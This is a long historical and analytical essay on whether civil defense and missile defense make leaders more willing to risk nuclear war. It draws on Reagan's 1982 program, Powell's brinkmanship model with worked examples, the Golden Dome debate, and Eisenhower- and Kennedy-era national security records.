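In March 1982 the Reagan administration announced a seven-year, $4.2 billion civil defense program. A few weeks earlier, President Reagan had directed in National Security Decision Directive 26 (NSDD-26), the White House's *US Civil Defense Policy* (1982), that civil defense should "enhance deterrence and stability", reduce the chance of coercion in a crisis, help a substantial portion of the population survive, and help with natural disasters.

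Much of this repeated Carter's policy. NSDD-26 kept nuclear weapons as "the preponderant factor in maintaining deterrence", although the Center for Defense Information thought Reagan had significantly changed that principle. But Reagan did make some changes. Carter's staff had wanted to avoid a large imbalance in protection, while Reagan wanted civil defense to help maintain the perception that the strategic balance was "favorable to the US". He also called for the population to survive "even in a protracted general war", and for plans to protect key industries and build 4 million blast shelter spaces for their workers.

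The directive contains no claim that the United States could win a nuclear war. It also promises less than the version it replaced, evidently because someone in the government thought the first promise was too strong. The earlier directive, which the White House issued on February 3, would "ensure" the survival of at least 80 percent of the population by the end of 1987. The replacement, issued three weeks later, made 80 percent an approximate goal for 1989, on the assumption that the Soviet Union would attack mainly military and industrial targets.

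The plan's cost was also uncertain. The $4.2 billion figure left out the blast shelters, which the Center thought could cost as much as $10 billion. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the White House budget office both had reservations about the expense.

### Talk of winning

The program might have attracted less attention if people close to the administration had not talked about winning a nuclear war. Three statements drew most of the criticism.

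In January 1980, Robert Scheer of the Los Angeles Times asked George H. W. Bush, who was running for president, how anyone could win a nuclear exchange. Bush answered that a side could win if its command system, its industry and a percentage of its citizens survived, and if it did more damage than it suffered. When Scheer asked whether he meant 2 or 5 percent, Bush said that more than that would survive. He was explaining why he rejected the idea that the United States already had enough weapons, not proposing a war, and he attributed the "ugly concept" of a winner to Soviet planners. But he had described survival as part of victory, and he became vice president a year later.

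Colin Gray and Keith Payne went further that summer in *Victory Is Possible*, an article in Foreign Policy. Both worked at the Hudson Institute, which Herman Kahn had helped to found, and they developed Kahn's argument that a country must be able to survive a war if its threats are to be believed. They wanted the United States to plan to defeat the Soviet Union while limiting the damage to a level from which America could recover. With attacks on Soviet forces, missile and air defenses, and civil defense, they thought American casualties could fall to about 20 million. The article is milder than its title, since they presented the plan as a way to deter war and admitted that it might fail. Yet they complained that fear of its own losses could paralyze the United States, and they wanted to reduce that fear, so critics needed little interpretation to support their charge. But the defenses they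 wanted went far beyond an evacuation plan.

The most famous line came from Thomas K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense. He told Scheer that people could survive by digging a hole, covering it with doors and throwing three feet of dirt on top, and that everyone would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around". TIME's *Dig a Hole* and the Center for Defense Information print these sentences in different orders, so at least one rearranged them. In Scheer's longer account, Jones was describing the Soviet approach, in which most people leave the cities before they dig. Jones had also conceded elsewhere, Weinstein notes, that shelters inside cities "could not help much" against an attack meant to kill the population.

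In context, Jones seems less ridiculous but hardly cautious. He fitted the description of a policymaker whose beliefs went beyond the evidence as well as any official did. He had managed tests at Boeing in which engineers buried machines, packed them in crushable material and set off TNT nearby. The company concluded from these tests that much of American industry could protect itself within four to six days. The engineers did not measure radiation or test whether a factory could run without power, supplies or customers.

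A Senate subcommittee summoned Jones to explain himself, but the Pentagon sent Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, in his place. Perle said that preparing for an attack did not mean the government was doing less to prevent one. According to TIME, the senators still wanted to hear from Jones, apparently because they feared he spoke for the Pentagon.

All four men were talking about what would happen in a war, and none of them described a risk that the United States should take because its citizens could dig shelters. Their statements show that some people near the top of the government held the belief the critics feared, but not that it changed a decision.

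### The physicians and FEMA

Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of doctors who campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued that medicine could do little after a nuclear war. Doctors and hospitals were concentrated in the cities that bombs would destroy, and one large explosion could cause more severe burn cases than the country's special burn beds could hold. Zuckerman quotes the group's conclusion that "There is no effective civil defense." Blast, heat and radiation would kill people in shelters, and fallout would reach those who had evacuated.

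FEMA replied that a nuclear war would be an unparalleled disaster but not "an unmitigated disaster", and that preparation could save tens of millions of people. FEMA had the stronger argument on whether preparation could save lives. The doctors showed that many of the injured would die untreated, but a person 60 miles from the explosion with earth piled around him has a better chance of surviving than someone beneath it. James Holton, FEMA's director of public affairs, complained that people who wanted to prevent a war would not go on to ask what to do if one came.

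The doctors and their allies developed the argument in *The Counterfeit Ark* (1984), a book of essays on crisis relocation that Jennifer Leaning and Langley Keyes edited. They examined the plan's assumptions about warning, transport, food and behavior, and argued that it offered a false refuge. Such a refuge could also encourage the false confidence that critics had warned of in 1961.

The Heritage Foundation accepted many of the practical criticisms, including that the plans suffered from unrealistic training, poor transport and weak food distribution. But it argued that critics had left out missile defense, which Reagan had proposed in 1983. If new weapons shot down most Soviet warheads, it argued, evacuation and shelters could protect people from the rest. This was a reasonable argument about a future program, but the missile defense did not exist in 1984, so it could not fix the problems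 with FEMA's existing plan.

Heritage said that critics confused prudent preparation with a desire to fight. This answers anyone who accused FEMA of wanting a war, but not the claim that survival planning makes catastrophe more acceptable to leaders, which applies even to leaders who want peace. Heritage relied on a very similar claim when it argued that protection would make Americans look more willing to retaliate.

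### The cities that refused

The plan relied on towns and counties to do most of the work, which gave opponents a practical way to stop it. Southern Exposure's *Duck and Cover*, from late 1982, lists Cambridge, San Francisco, Sacramento, New York City, Houston and Greensboro among the places that had rejected relocation planning. FEMA wanted plans for more than 3,000 areas but had approved fewer than 400.

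In Greensboro, North Carolina, the objections came from Marilyn Braun, the local emergency manager. She and her assistant, Ed Deaton, spent more than three years studying the government's plans for Guilford County, which includes Greensboro. They found that the county was paying $1,200 a year to store outdated medical supplies and food unfit to eat. Officials had put "Fallout Shelter" signs on buildings without making the improvements needed to turn them into shelters.

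The relocation plan was worse because it would send 360,000 people into six neighboring counties, one of which had three doctors and was about to lose one. Federal planners told Braun to expect five to seven one-megaton explosions, which she said would leave no Guilford County. She told a House subcommittee in April 1982 that she had begun to question the objectivity of the material FEMA gave her.

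Braun complained that she could not protect people, and that telling residents otherwise was a hoax. She had no moral objection to protecting them and said it would be a great gift to the community if she could. She was not making the charge about leaders, though she did ask why senior officials, who had a hollowed-out mountain in Virginia set aside for them, did not just carry shovels. Southern Exposure made the broader accusation in its introduction that FEMA might bring war closer by spreading the idea of life after it.

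In Virginia, the numbers alone made one evacuation plan impractical. An official proposed sending 19,000 people from Alexandria to Webster Springs, West Virginia, which had fewer than 1,000 residents and two grocery stores. The town's mayor had not heard of the plan, and the Alexandria City Council rejected it unanimously. FEMA maintained that studies of past evacuations showed overwhelmingly law-abiding behavior, but even law-abiding evacuees would have quickly bought all the food in the town's stores.

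A city council's refusal does not mean that most residents objected. Heritage cited 1982 polls in which about two-thirds of Americans wanted a relocation plan. Many people could sensibly want a plan and still think the one offered was bad.

### Protect and Survive

Britain had a similar quarrel at the same time. The government had prepared a booklet, *Protect and Survive*, to hand out when war seemed near, but published it in 1980 after newspapers took an interest. It included instructions for building an inner refuge by leaning doors against a wall and covering them with bags of earth. In January 1980, the historian Michael Howard had argued in a letter to The Times that Britain's deterrent would not be believable without enough civil defense to protect much of the population from a limited strike. E. P. Thompson, a historian and peace campaigner, answered with a pamphlet, *Protest and Survive*,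 accusing the authorities of preparing the public's mind for nuclear war.

In Britain, too, so many councils refused to take part in Hard Rock, a national civil defense exercise planned for autumn 1982, that the government called it off. The British dispute closely resembled the American one, although Britain probably would not have made the decision to start a nuclear war. Thompson's argument therefore applied mainly to whether the public would accept American missiles on British soil.

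### What happened to the plan

Congress never fully funded Reagan's program. He asked for $252 million for 1983, $310 million for 1984 and $355 million for 1985. By Heritage's figures, Congress approved $148 million, $169 million and $190 million, a little over half. More than half of the program's $4.2 billion was to be spent in 1988 and 1989, and the expansion was in trouble long before then. But Congress did not want to end civil defense. In May 1984 the House voted 301 to 87 against a proposal to stop FEMA from spending anything on preparations for nuclear war.

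The administration also lost interest. The Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* (1985) complained that the White House budget office had proposed to leave the country with little civil defense, just as Reagan was praising missile defense in his State of the Union message. In February 1987 Reagan replaced NSDD-26 with the White House directive *U.S. Civil Defense* (1987). It kept civil defense as part of national security, but its first listed principle was to support state and local governments in preparing for all kinds of hazard, to the extent that this also helped prepare for an attack.

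Local refusals, cost and the difficulty of moving 150 million people all helped to defeat crisis relocation. The charge that survival planning emboldens leaders gave opponents a reason to fight even a cheap plan, but they could have defeated crisis relocation without it.

Reagan's defenders can point to his radio address of April 17, 1982, seven weeks after he signed NSDD-26, in which he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". People often remember the statement from his 1985 summit with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, as if he had changed his mind after the civil defense quarrel. But in 1982 he was already denying in public that anyone could win a nuclear war while supporting a plan for surviving one, which counts against the claim that survival planning must go with a belief in victory.

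Reagan's statement in April 1982 that a nuclear war cannot be won is weaker evidence about whether civil defense would have led him to take more risks. A president who believes that may still press an opponent harder if he expects 80 percent of the population to survive. Reagan also had political reasons to reassure voters at the time, because the campaign to freeze nuclear weapons was growing fast. And because the United States never built the civil defense system described in NSDD-26, he never had to make a decision in a crisis with that protection in place.

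## When would protection lead a rational leader to take more risk?

Kennedy and Reagan got only part of the protection they asked for, so their records cannot show how a well-protected president would behave in a crisis. A simple model can show whether a careful and well-informed leader would have a reason to take more risk, and roughly how much more, but it cannot show what a president would actually do.

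### Smaller losses weaken prevention

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes two ways of dealing with a possible loss. "Self-insurance" makes the loss smaller, as a sprinkler system does in a fire, while "self-protection" makes it less likely, as careful wiring does. The distinction fits nuclear war well, although the names are awkward because a fallout shelter counts as self-insurance and an arms treaty as self-protection. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the distinction to the measures that countries take for their own security.

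The expected loss from a disaster is p × L, where p is the chance that it happens and L is the loss if it does. A preventive measure that lowers the chance by Δp reduces the expected loss by Δp × L, so anything that halves L also halves this reduction. Suppose a diplomatic concession would cut the chance of war from 2 percent to 1 percent. If war would cause a loss of 190 units, the concession reduces the expected loss by 1.9 units. If shelters have cut the loss from war to 95 units, the concession reduces the expected loss by only 0.95. A leader who counts the concession as a political loss of 1.5 units would make it without the shelters but refuse it with them.

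Insurers can partly remedy this problem by charging customers less for taking precautions, if they can observe those precautions. When they cannot, insurance usually discourages precautions, according to Healthcare Economist's summary of Ehrlich and Becker's article. The cost of a president's shelters does not rise when he takes a harder line.

### A worked example

Brinkmanship means pressing an opponent in a crisis by deliberately accepting a shared risk of disaster. The strategist Thomas Schelling used the idea to explain how a leader can threaten a war that would destroy his own country. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) describes a leader who raises the risk that events will get out of control, rather than threatening to start the war on purpose, and hopes the other side will find the danger unbearable before he does.

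Suppose a leader gains V if his opponent yields, loses L if disaster comes, and gets nothing if he backs down. If the chance of disaster is r, holding out is worth (1 − r)V − rL to him. This is better than backing down as long as r is less than V/(V + L), so that is the largest risk he would accept. With V = 10 and L = 190, his limit is 10/200, or 5 percent. If shelters halve L to 95, his limit rises to 10/105, or about 9.5 percent.

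At the old limit, his expected loss was 5 percent of 190, or 9.5. At the new one, it is about 9.5 percent of 95, or 9.05. The shelters would have halved his expected loss if he had kept accepting a 5 percent risk, but because he accepts more, they reduce it by about a twentieth.

The shelters leave foreigners worse off, because the leader does not count their deaths and the shelters do not cover them. If a disaster would also do 100 units of harm abroad, the expected harm there rises from 5 to about 9.5, and the total for everyone rises from 14.5 to about 18.6. The total would rise even if the foreign harm were much smaller. With this formula, the shelters increase total expected harm whenever the harm he ignores is greater than V, the value to him of winning. Allies have reason to notice this added risk, and Watts (2020) warns in *A Double-Edged Sword*, a study of American missile defense,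 that an ally could come to fear that the United States would drag it into a war.

The example assumes that the leader goes all the way to his limit, believes that the shelters work, and faces an opponent who does not react to them.

### If the leader stops short of his limit

V/(V + L) is the most risk a leader would run if he were sure that running it would win the crisis. Few leaders would go that far, because in a real crisis they do not know how much risk will be enough. Powell calls this limit the state's resolve and includes the cost of giving in, which raises it. He then treats the crisis as an auction in which each side bids the risk it will tolerate. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run the level of risk that the lower bidder bid. Each time the risk rises, the opponent may quit or events may get out of control.

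Leaders in this auction are fairly cautious. In Powell's illustration, each side thinks the other's limit is as likely to be below 10 percent as above it. A state whose own limit is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent.

So the example overstates how much risk the leader would run, but it may understate how strongly he responds to protection. Powell does not work out the shelter case, but his bidding formula can be applied to it, using the same beliefs and an opponent who does not know about the shelters. The leader then runs a risk of about 0.6 percent without shelters and 1.4 percent with them. His own country's expected loss rises from about 1.1 to 1.4, so the shelters leave his citizens worse off on average. He still prefers the new position because he wins more often. A leader who stops early gives up the chance that his opponent was about to yield, and shelters reduce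 the harm he risks by waiting to find out. The size of the increase in risk depends on the beliefs Powell assumed, and it could be smaller with different ones.

### If the leader is wrong about the protection

What matters to the leader's choice is the loss he expects, while what matters to everyone else is the loss that would occur. The two can differ in either direction. Here are the possibilities for a leader who goes to his limit, with 100 units of harm abroad:

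| Situation | Risk he accepts | Expected loss at home | Expected harm abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shelters | 5% | 9.5 | 5 |
| Shelters work, and he trusts them | 9.5% | 9.05 | 9.5 |
| Shelters fail, but he trusts them | 9.5% | 18.1 | 9.5 |
| Shelters work, but he does not trust them | 5% | 4.75 | 5 |

The professors who warned of "a false sense of security" in 1961 were describing the third row, which is the worst for everyone. The best outcome occurs when the shelters work but the leader ignores them in deciding what to risk. That would be an odd goal for a government, which would have to build effective shelters and persuade its own president that they didn't work.

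Honest estimates of how well defenses work would remove the third row of the table but not the second. Powell stresses that the greater risk in his model does not come from overconfidence. A president who knew exactly how well his defenses worked would still take more risk than one who had none.

### If the opponent reacts

Powell wrote shortly after President George W. Bush ordered a national missile defense in December 2002. Interceptors stop warheads before they land, so they are not quite survival planning, but Powell models them as one would model a shelter. The enemy can still attack, but a defense with effectiveness e, between 0 and 1, reduces the loss from L to (1 − e)L.

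The United States first decides whether to intervene against a small nuclear state, which then decides whether to resist. If it resists, the two sides compete by raising the risk. As the defense improves, the United States becomes more likely to intervene and accepts more risk when it does, while the small state becomes more likely to back down. Powell found that these effects are modest unless the defense is very good. The formula helps to explain why. In the worked example, the leader's limit rises from 5 percent to 9.5 percent with a defense that is 50 percent effective, to 21 percent with one that is 80 percent effective, and to 51 percent with one that is 95 percent effective. FEMA forecast that crisis relocation would reduce deaths from 60 percent of Americans to 20 percent, which would put the limit at about 14 percent if the leader's loss were proportional to deaths.

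In Powell's illustration, the opponent's growing caution cancels out the president's growing boldness only when the defense is close to perfect. Without any defense, both sides know that the small state cares more about the dispute, so the United States gives way early and the risk is low. A fairly good defense makes it unclear which side will hold out longer, so each may press on, believing the other is about to quit. The chance of a nuclear attack therefore rises as the defense improves, and starts to fall only when the small state can see that it is outmatched. Even the chance that a weapon gets through and hits the United States rises until the defense is very effective. Powell chose his numbers to illustrate the argument, so they do not show where the turning point would lie for any real system.

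This result counts against the Heritage Foundation's 1984 argument that similar levels of protection on both sides would be stabilizing. In Powell's model, a contest is more dangerous when the opponents are well matched in resolve and it is uncertain who will yield. Equal shelters would produce equal resolve only if both governments also cared equally about the dispute. Even if they didn't, a program meant to close a gap in protection could make it harder to tell who would yield.

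Over several years, an opponent can also build more weapons. If he builds enough to bring the leader's expected loss back to 190, the limit falls back to 5 percent, and the country has paid for a defense that makes it no safer and its leader no more willing to take risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) suggests that Congress ask how Russia and China would change their nuclear forces in response to the missile shield against all opponents that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. Russia has already announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo, and War on the Rocks reports that it designed both to avoid American defenses. But CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity with China* notes that Russia and China have been building their own defenses, so not everything they do is a reaction to Washington.

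Missile defense also gives an opponent a reason to fear attack that a basement shelter does not. The Arms Control Association's *Trump's Misguided "Golden Dome" Gambit* explains that the United States might destroy most of China's missiles in a first strike and use interceptors to "mop-up" the few that survived. Interceptors could be quite effective against those few even if they were useless against a full attack. Evidence about Golden Dome may therefore overstate how strongly an opponent would react to shelters.

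### When the effect vanishes

The effect doesn't apply to accidental wars that would start whatever the leader did, because shelters reduce the loss from those wars without changing their likelihood. Suppose the leader in the example faces a 5 percent chance of such a war, in addition to the 5 percent risk he accepts in the crisis without shelters. Shelters then cut his country's expected loss from about 19 to about 13.8, a much larger reduction than before, even though he takes nearly twice as much risk in the crisis.

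Accidents during a crisis are different because, in Schelling's account, leaders deliberately accept some chance of them. For example, if a submarine captain started a war by misreading an order during a blockade, protection could have affected the leader's decision to order the blockade.

The effect may also disappear if the loss would still be intolerable after protection, although the formula alone does not guarantee this. If L is 100,000 and V is 10, the leader will accept a risk of up to about 0.01 percent. Halving L doubles that limit to 0.02 percent, which is still tiny but offers little comfort if foreign losses would be enormous. The effect disappears completely only if the leader sees no important difference between the loss with protection and the loss without it.

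McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, seems to have seen it that way. Powell quotes his view that any decision that led to even one bomb on one city would be a "catastrophic blunder". A program that cut the damage from fifty cities to twenty-five would give a president who agreed very little encouragement to take risks. IPPNW's *Golden Dome or Golden Scam?* (2026), from an international federation of physicians who oppose nuclear weapons, estimates that more than 300 warheads would get through the proposed Golden Dome shield even in the best case. If that is right, and Bundy's view is typical, the shield would not make a president bolder toward Russia, but it might toward North Korea, which has far fewer missiles.

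Protection also has no effect on risk-taking if no one, including the opponent, trusts it, and any lives it saves are then a clear gain. Wohrer and Fayet (2026) call Golden Dome's promise of total protection illusory but think it could restart an arms race. Russia and China said in May 2025 that the United States was using the program to undermine their ability to retaliate. An American president who doesn't trust the shield might behave as cautiously as before and still face a more heavily armed opponent because of it.

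### When protection lowers the risk

Advocates can accept nearly all of this and still conclude that protection makes war less likely. Kahn argued that opponents would start fewer crises because a protected country's threats are easier to believe. If the leader's risk in each crisis rises from 5 to 9.5 percent, as in the example, the overall chance of disaster stays the same if the number of crises falls by just under half, such as from ten to a little over five. If the number falls further, everyone is safer, including foreigners.

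Powell's model does not refute this argument, because it begins after the small state has done something provocative, when the United States decides whether to intervene. The model leaves out the decision to provoke, so its finding that protection raises the risk applies only to a confrontation that has already begun. In a later model by Powell, the challenger chooses how much military power to use, and uses less when the defender is likely to be the more resolute side. This gives the advocates some support if protection makes the defender look more resolute.

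Other formal work is divided on whether defenses are stabilizing. Bania extended the brinkmanship model to defenses whose effectiveness is uncertain and concluded that national defenses tend to destabilize. Stephen Quackenbush used a different theory of deterrence and found that national missile defense "can enhance deterrence stability" (quoted in Zagare 2013, *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*). Schram and Kenkel (2024) help to explain how models can reach opposite conclusions. They find that more resolute states generally take greater risks when a crisis is purely a contest of nerves. But when resolve also affects how hard a state will compete with limited means, a more resolute state may choose less risky means. It is less clear that shelters would have this second effect, since they reduce a state's losses in a nuclear disaster but not in a conventional fight.

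Keith Payne, who had argued in *Victory Is Possible* that fear of its own losses could paralyze the United States, makes a similar case in *Why Does America Need Golden Dome?* (2025). He says that Russia and China hope to use threats to keep American leaders from defending their allies, and that fear of escalation has already made those leaders very cautious about helping Ukraine. In his view, a shield would make such threats less useful. He also wants it to protect American nuclear forces, so that an enemy could not hope to destroy them in a surprise attack. He concludes that the better the defense is in war, the better it deters war, with "no trade-offs in this regard."

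The first part of his argument has the same trade-off as Kahn's, because a president who fears escalation less will run risks he would previously have refused. Opponents would have to back down often enough to make up for the times they did not. He also tells critics that deterrence depends on the opponent's vulnerability, not America's. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks Moscow would stop fearing retaliation, but it does not address what restrains Washington.

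The second part of his argument is stronger. Protecting missiles and command centers does little to reduce the civilian deaths a president expects, so it gives the president little reason to take more risk, but it allows a longer wait before retaliating. An Atlantic Council proposal would defend only a narrow set of such targets and some critical infrastructure, partly to give the president more room to decide in a nuclear crisis.

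Both sides also cite Israel's experience. Payne credits its missile defenses with stopping about 90 percent of the more than 500 missiles Iran launched in the twelve-day war of June 2025. Without them, he argues, Israel would have had to attack Iran much more heavily. Bermant (2026), in *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War*, argues that confidence in those defenses helped persuade Israel to start its air attacks. Bermant also gives counterexamples. In 2012 the Iron Dome system removed the need for a ground offensive in Gaza, and after defenses stopped almost all of an Iranian attack in April 2024, President Joe Biden treated the success as a reason for restraint.

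These claims are compatible. Good defenses may make a government more willing to start a war and then put it under less pressure to widen it. But neither writer cites a record of what Israeli leaders said to one another, so both infer motives from what happened. The charge that protection encourages risk-taking is also much easier to support for missiles with conventional warheads, because a defense that stops nine out of ten can keep the losses bearable.

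### What to measure

To test whether protection leads a leader to take more risk, a record of his choices before and after he learned about it would have to include his own estimate of the losses. An official forecast is not a substitute if he never read it or did not believe it. The record would also have to show how much the difference in losses mattered to him. A president equally horrified by 20 million and 40 million deaths would have no reason to change his policy if shelters reduced the expected toll from 40 million to 20 million.

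The stakes also have to stay the same. In the worked example, doubling V to 20 raises the limit to 9.5 percent, and halving L has the same effect. Kennedy's conduct over Berlin in 1961 could therefore reflect either his shelter plan or a belief that the city mattered more.

Researchers would also have to ask whether the leader could have avoided the risk, and count any harm to people he ignored. To support the advocates' case, they would need evidence from the opponent's government that it knew about the protection, believed in it, and gave up a challenge because of it. Such evidence is easy to miss, because a crisis that never happened leaves few documents. Studies limited to crises will therefore tend to find the harm from protection and miss its main benefit, if it has one.

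## Did civil defense affect American presidents in nuclear crises?

Dwight Eisenhower and John F. Kennedy talked privately with their advisers about how many Americans would survive a nuclear war. Note-takers summarized some of these conversations, and Kennedy taped at least one. These records are better evidence than speeches because most of the speakers did not expect the public ever to learn what they said.

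### Eisenhower's shelter debate

On November 7, 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the Gaither Report, a secret report on defending the country against nuclear attack. The panel recommended making American bombers harder to destroy on the ground and building fallout shelters across the country. The shelters would cost $22.5 billion, more than half the country's annual military spending.

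Eisenhower heard the report with the National Security Council, his senior advisers on defense and foreign policy. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council*, he asked whether the panel meant to bring back government controls on the economy. He said that leaders in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole program, whatever it did to the people. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, warned that if Americans built shelters and Europeans could not, the United States could write off its European allies.

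The council discussed shelters again on January 16, 1958, and this time officials argued directly about whether protection would embolden American leaders. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*, Leo Hoegh, the head of the Federal Civil Defense Administration, said that shelters might save 50 million people. He also argued that they would convince the enemy that the United States could survive an attack and was therefore ready to retaliate, and that they would strengthen American diplomats in negotiations. Herman Kahn published much the same argument two years later.

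Dulles doubted that shelters would make diplomats bolder. He thought a large program would lead Americans to think their government had lost faith in deterrence. Fallout shelters would also leave many people in the cities exposed, and those people might want peace on any terms. He objected that the program "would make us less bold". Like Hoegh, he wanted a government that could stand firm, but the two disagreed about whether shelters would help.

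According to the minutes, nobody at the meeting objected that shelters might make a president too willing to fight. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, came closer to the critics' fear about adversaries when he suggested that the Soviet Union might attack before the shelters were finished. George Allen, who ran the government's overseas information agency, said Europeans already thought Americans had a war psychosis. Dulles wondered aloud whether the two superpowers should agree not to build shelters, an idea the Federation of American Scientists put forward in 1961.

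Eisenhower's doubts about shelters were mostly about scale. He said that losses as large as the forecasts suggested would completely paralyze the country, leaving no reason for shelters. The United States could destroy Russia too, which would leave "two wounded giants doing nothing". He asked his officials to study what "manageable proportions" for a disaster would be. He thought that if better air defenses could save some cities and communications, shelters might improve the country's chances.

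Vice President Richard Nixon asked the council to suppose that 40 million people would die with shelters and 60 million without them, and said that the United States was finished either way. A leader who believes this has no reason to take more risks because the country has shelters, but the reasoning gives little weight to the 20 million lives they would save. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, replied that war might come despite deterrence, and that survivors would be demoralized to learn that their government had done nothing to protect them.

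Cost was also a problem. The budget director's charts showed a five-year surplus with only the panel's most urgent military measures, but a $19 billion deficit if the shelters were added. Yet the council said in its formal decision that cost was not the determining factor. It declined to start a national program, put most of the emphasis on retaliation and on shooting down attackers, and accepted fallout shelter only as a concept for further study. It also told officials to avoid "creating public overconfidence in shelter". That warning was the closest the council came to the charge that survival planning encourages risk, and it concerned the public rather than the president.

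In March, Eisenhower told the National Security Council that he had asked what a fallout shelter for 14 or 15 people would cost on his farm and was told $25,000 to $30,000. Few of his neighbors could afford that, he said, so they would complain that only the rich had protection and demand that the government build shelters for everyone. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 360th NSC Meeting* records his conclusion that the overall answer was to leave no doubt about American retaliation. Nixon advised doing as little as would satisfy the public. The council approved research, a survey, public education and a few prototype shelters. By July the approved measures came to about $11 million, according to the Office of the Historian's *Briefing note for the 372d NSC meeting*, while Hoegh had asked for $750 million to begin.

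That month, researchers from the Stanford Research Institute also told the council that the country could survive and recover from a massive attack in 1965 if it had fallout shelters. They assumed that the Soviet Union would attack only once, and that 90 percent of the people who escaped the blast and heat would use the shelters effectively. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at 372d NSC Meeting*, Eisenhower responds by asking about decontamination, emergency food, underground fuel tanks and how people would get in and out of the shelters.

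After the meeting, the president gathered advisers in his office to discuss a crisis in the Middle East, and American marines landed in Lebanon the next day. He had therefore heard a hopeful forecast of survival shortly before he sent troops abroad. But nothing in the minutes connects the two, and the forecast was about shelters that the country did not have.

### Did shelters enter the nuclear planning for Berlin?

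Kennedy heard much more aggressive options in 1961, when Khrushchev was threatening Western rights in Berlin. On July 20, five days before Kennedy's speech set off the public quarrel over shelters, the National Security Council received a secret annual evaluation of nuclear war. Colonel Howard Burris, Vice President Lyndon Johnson's military aide, wrote a short memo about the meeting, which The American Prospect (1994) published.

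According to Burris, Kennedy asked whether anyone had assessed the damage that a preemptive American attack would do to the Soviet Union. He asked what would happen if the United States struck in the winter of 1962, and CIA director Allen Dulles said the attack would be much less effective because fewer missiles would be ready. Kennedy then asked how long citizens would have to stay in shelters after an attack, and a member of the briefing team estimated two weeks.

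The American Prospect argues that this exchange explains the shelter program. In its view, backyard shelters were absurd as protection against a Soviet attack, but they could protect Americans from radiation that drifted around the world after an American first strike. If that was the purpose, it would be close to ideal evidence for the critics, because the government would have been building shelters to make its own first strike bearable.

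The inference is weak, however. Burris did not say whose bombs Kennedy had in mind when he asked about shelters, and any general war would have produced fallout in the United States. Kennedy had also asked Congress for a shelter program in May, two months before the briefing. The National Security Archive's *After Briefing on Likely Death Tolls, JFK Remarked* (2014), from a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes the meeting as a briefing on the consequences of nuclear war and includes Kennedy's comment afterward, "And We Call Ourselves the Human Race", in its title. The American Prospect itself concludes that Kennedy was determined never to make a first strike American policy.

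The best document on shelters and a first strike is *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961), a top-secret paper dated September 5. Carl Kaysen was a Harvard economist on the White House staff who had once been a consultant to the civil defense agency. He criticized the existing war plan as far too blunt. Carried out in full, it would kill 54 percent of the Soviet population, and Kaysen asked whether a president would really order that because Soviet troops had beaten three divisions in Germany. He suggested a smaller surprise attack in which about 41 bombers would hit the bases and missile sites that threatened the United States, which might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens.

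Kaysen then considered how many Americans would die if some Soviet weapons survived. He listed five things that would affect the number:

- how many Soviet weapons got through
- which targets they hit
- how many weapons, and of what size, struck each target
- whether they exploded in the air or on the ground
- what civil defenses people had, and how well they used them

He expected the country to have at best "an improvised shelter program", though he thought even improvised shelters could sharply reduce deaths from fallout. This gives the charge a little support, because he was trying to design a less frightful nuclear attack and counted on shelters to reduce the resulting deaths. But shelters were a small part of his case. He warned that only a few megatons on American cities could kill between 5 and 13 million people, since a handful of large bombs could nearly wipe out New York and Chicago,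 with or without fallout shelters.

Kaysen also mentioned civil defense among the steps the government could take once bombs had fallen on the Soviet Union. Waiting until then makes sense for a surprise attack, because an earlier evacuation would have revealed the plan. This kind of first strike therefore doesn't fit the critics' scenario well, since they describe a leader who moves his people to safety before attacking.

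On September 19, Kennedy received a summary of Kaysen's paper from General Maxwell Taylor, his military representative. The same day, Taylor passed on questions to the military about whether an attack could spare cities, whether a limited first strike was feasible, and how dangerous a false alarm would be (Burr, 2001, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*). Burr mentions no question about shelters. At a meeting the next day, General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, recommended striking first if a general nuclear war was inevitable. Kennedy made no recorded comment, but he asked his advisers to find out how quickly the Soviet Union could launch its missiles.

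That question suggests Kennedy was thinking about how many missiles would reach the United States, which mattered far more than how many basement shelters were stocked with water. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied in October without taking up Kaysen's limited plan, and Khrushchev soon dropped his deadline on Berlin. The notes of the September 20 meeting are brief, so Kennedy may have raised shelters without it being recorded.

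### Kennedy's question about Cuba

The most direct evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. After learning that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba, Kennedy announced on television on October 22 a naval quarantine to stop further weapons shipments. He had rejected an immediate air strike but was still preparing to invade. That day he told congressional leaders that American forces would be ready to invade within seven days, according to the JFK Library's podcast transcript *Duck and Cover* (2022).

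On October 23 Kennedy met with the ExComm, his crisis advisers, and questioned Steuart Pittman, his civil defense chief. In *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*, a transcript of the tape, Pittman discusses the part of the country that missiles in Cuba could reach, an arc of about 1,100 miles. Of the 92 million people living there, 40 million could fit in buildings with good fallout protection. Officials were still stocking those buildings with supplies.

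Kennedy said the most likely problem in the next ten days would come if he decided to invade Cuba, because the Soviet forces there might then fire their missiles. He asked whether the government could, "before we invade, evacuate these cities". He reasoned that people in the countryside would be away from the blast and that the government could try to protect them from radiation there.

Pittman answered that the only protection from fallout was in the cities, and that rural areas had little or none. An evacuation might therefore move people away from the explosions but leave them exposed to fallout. He added that evacuation might make sense if they knew there would be no nuclear response. This is puzzling, since there would then be little reason to leave. Perhaps he was thinking of an attack with conventional explosives.

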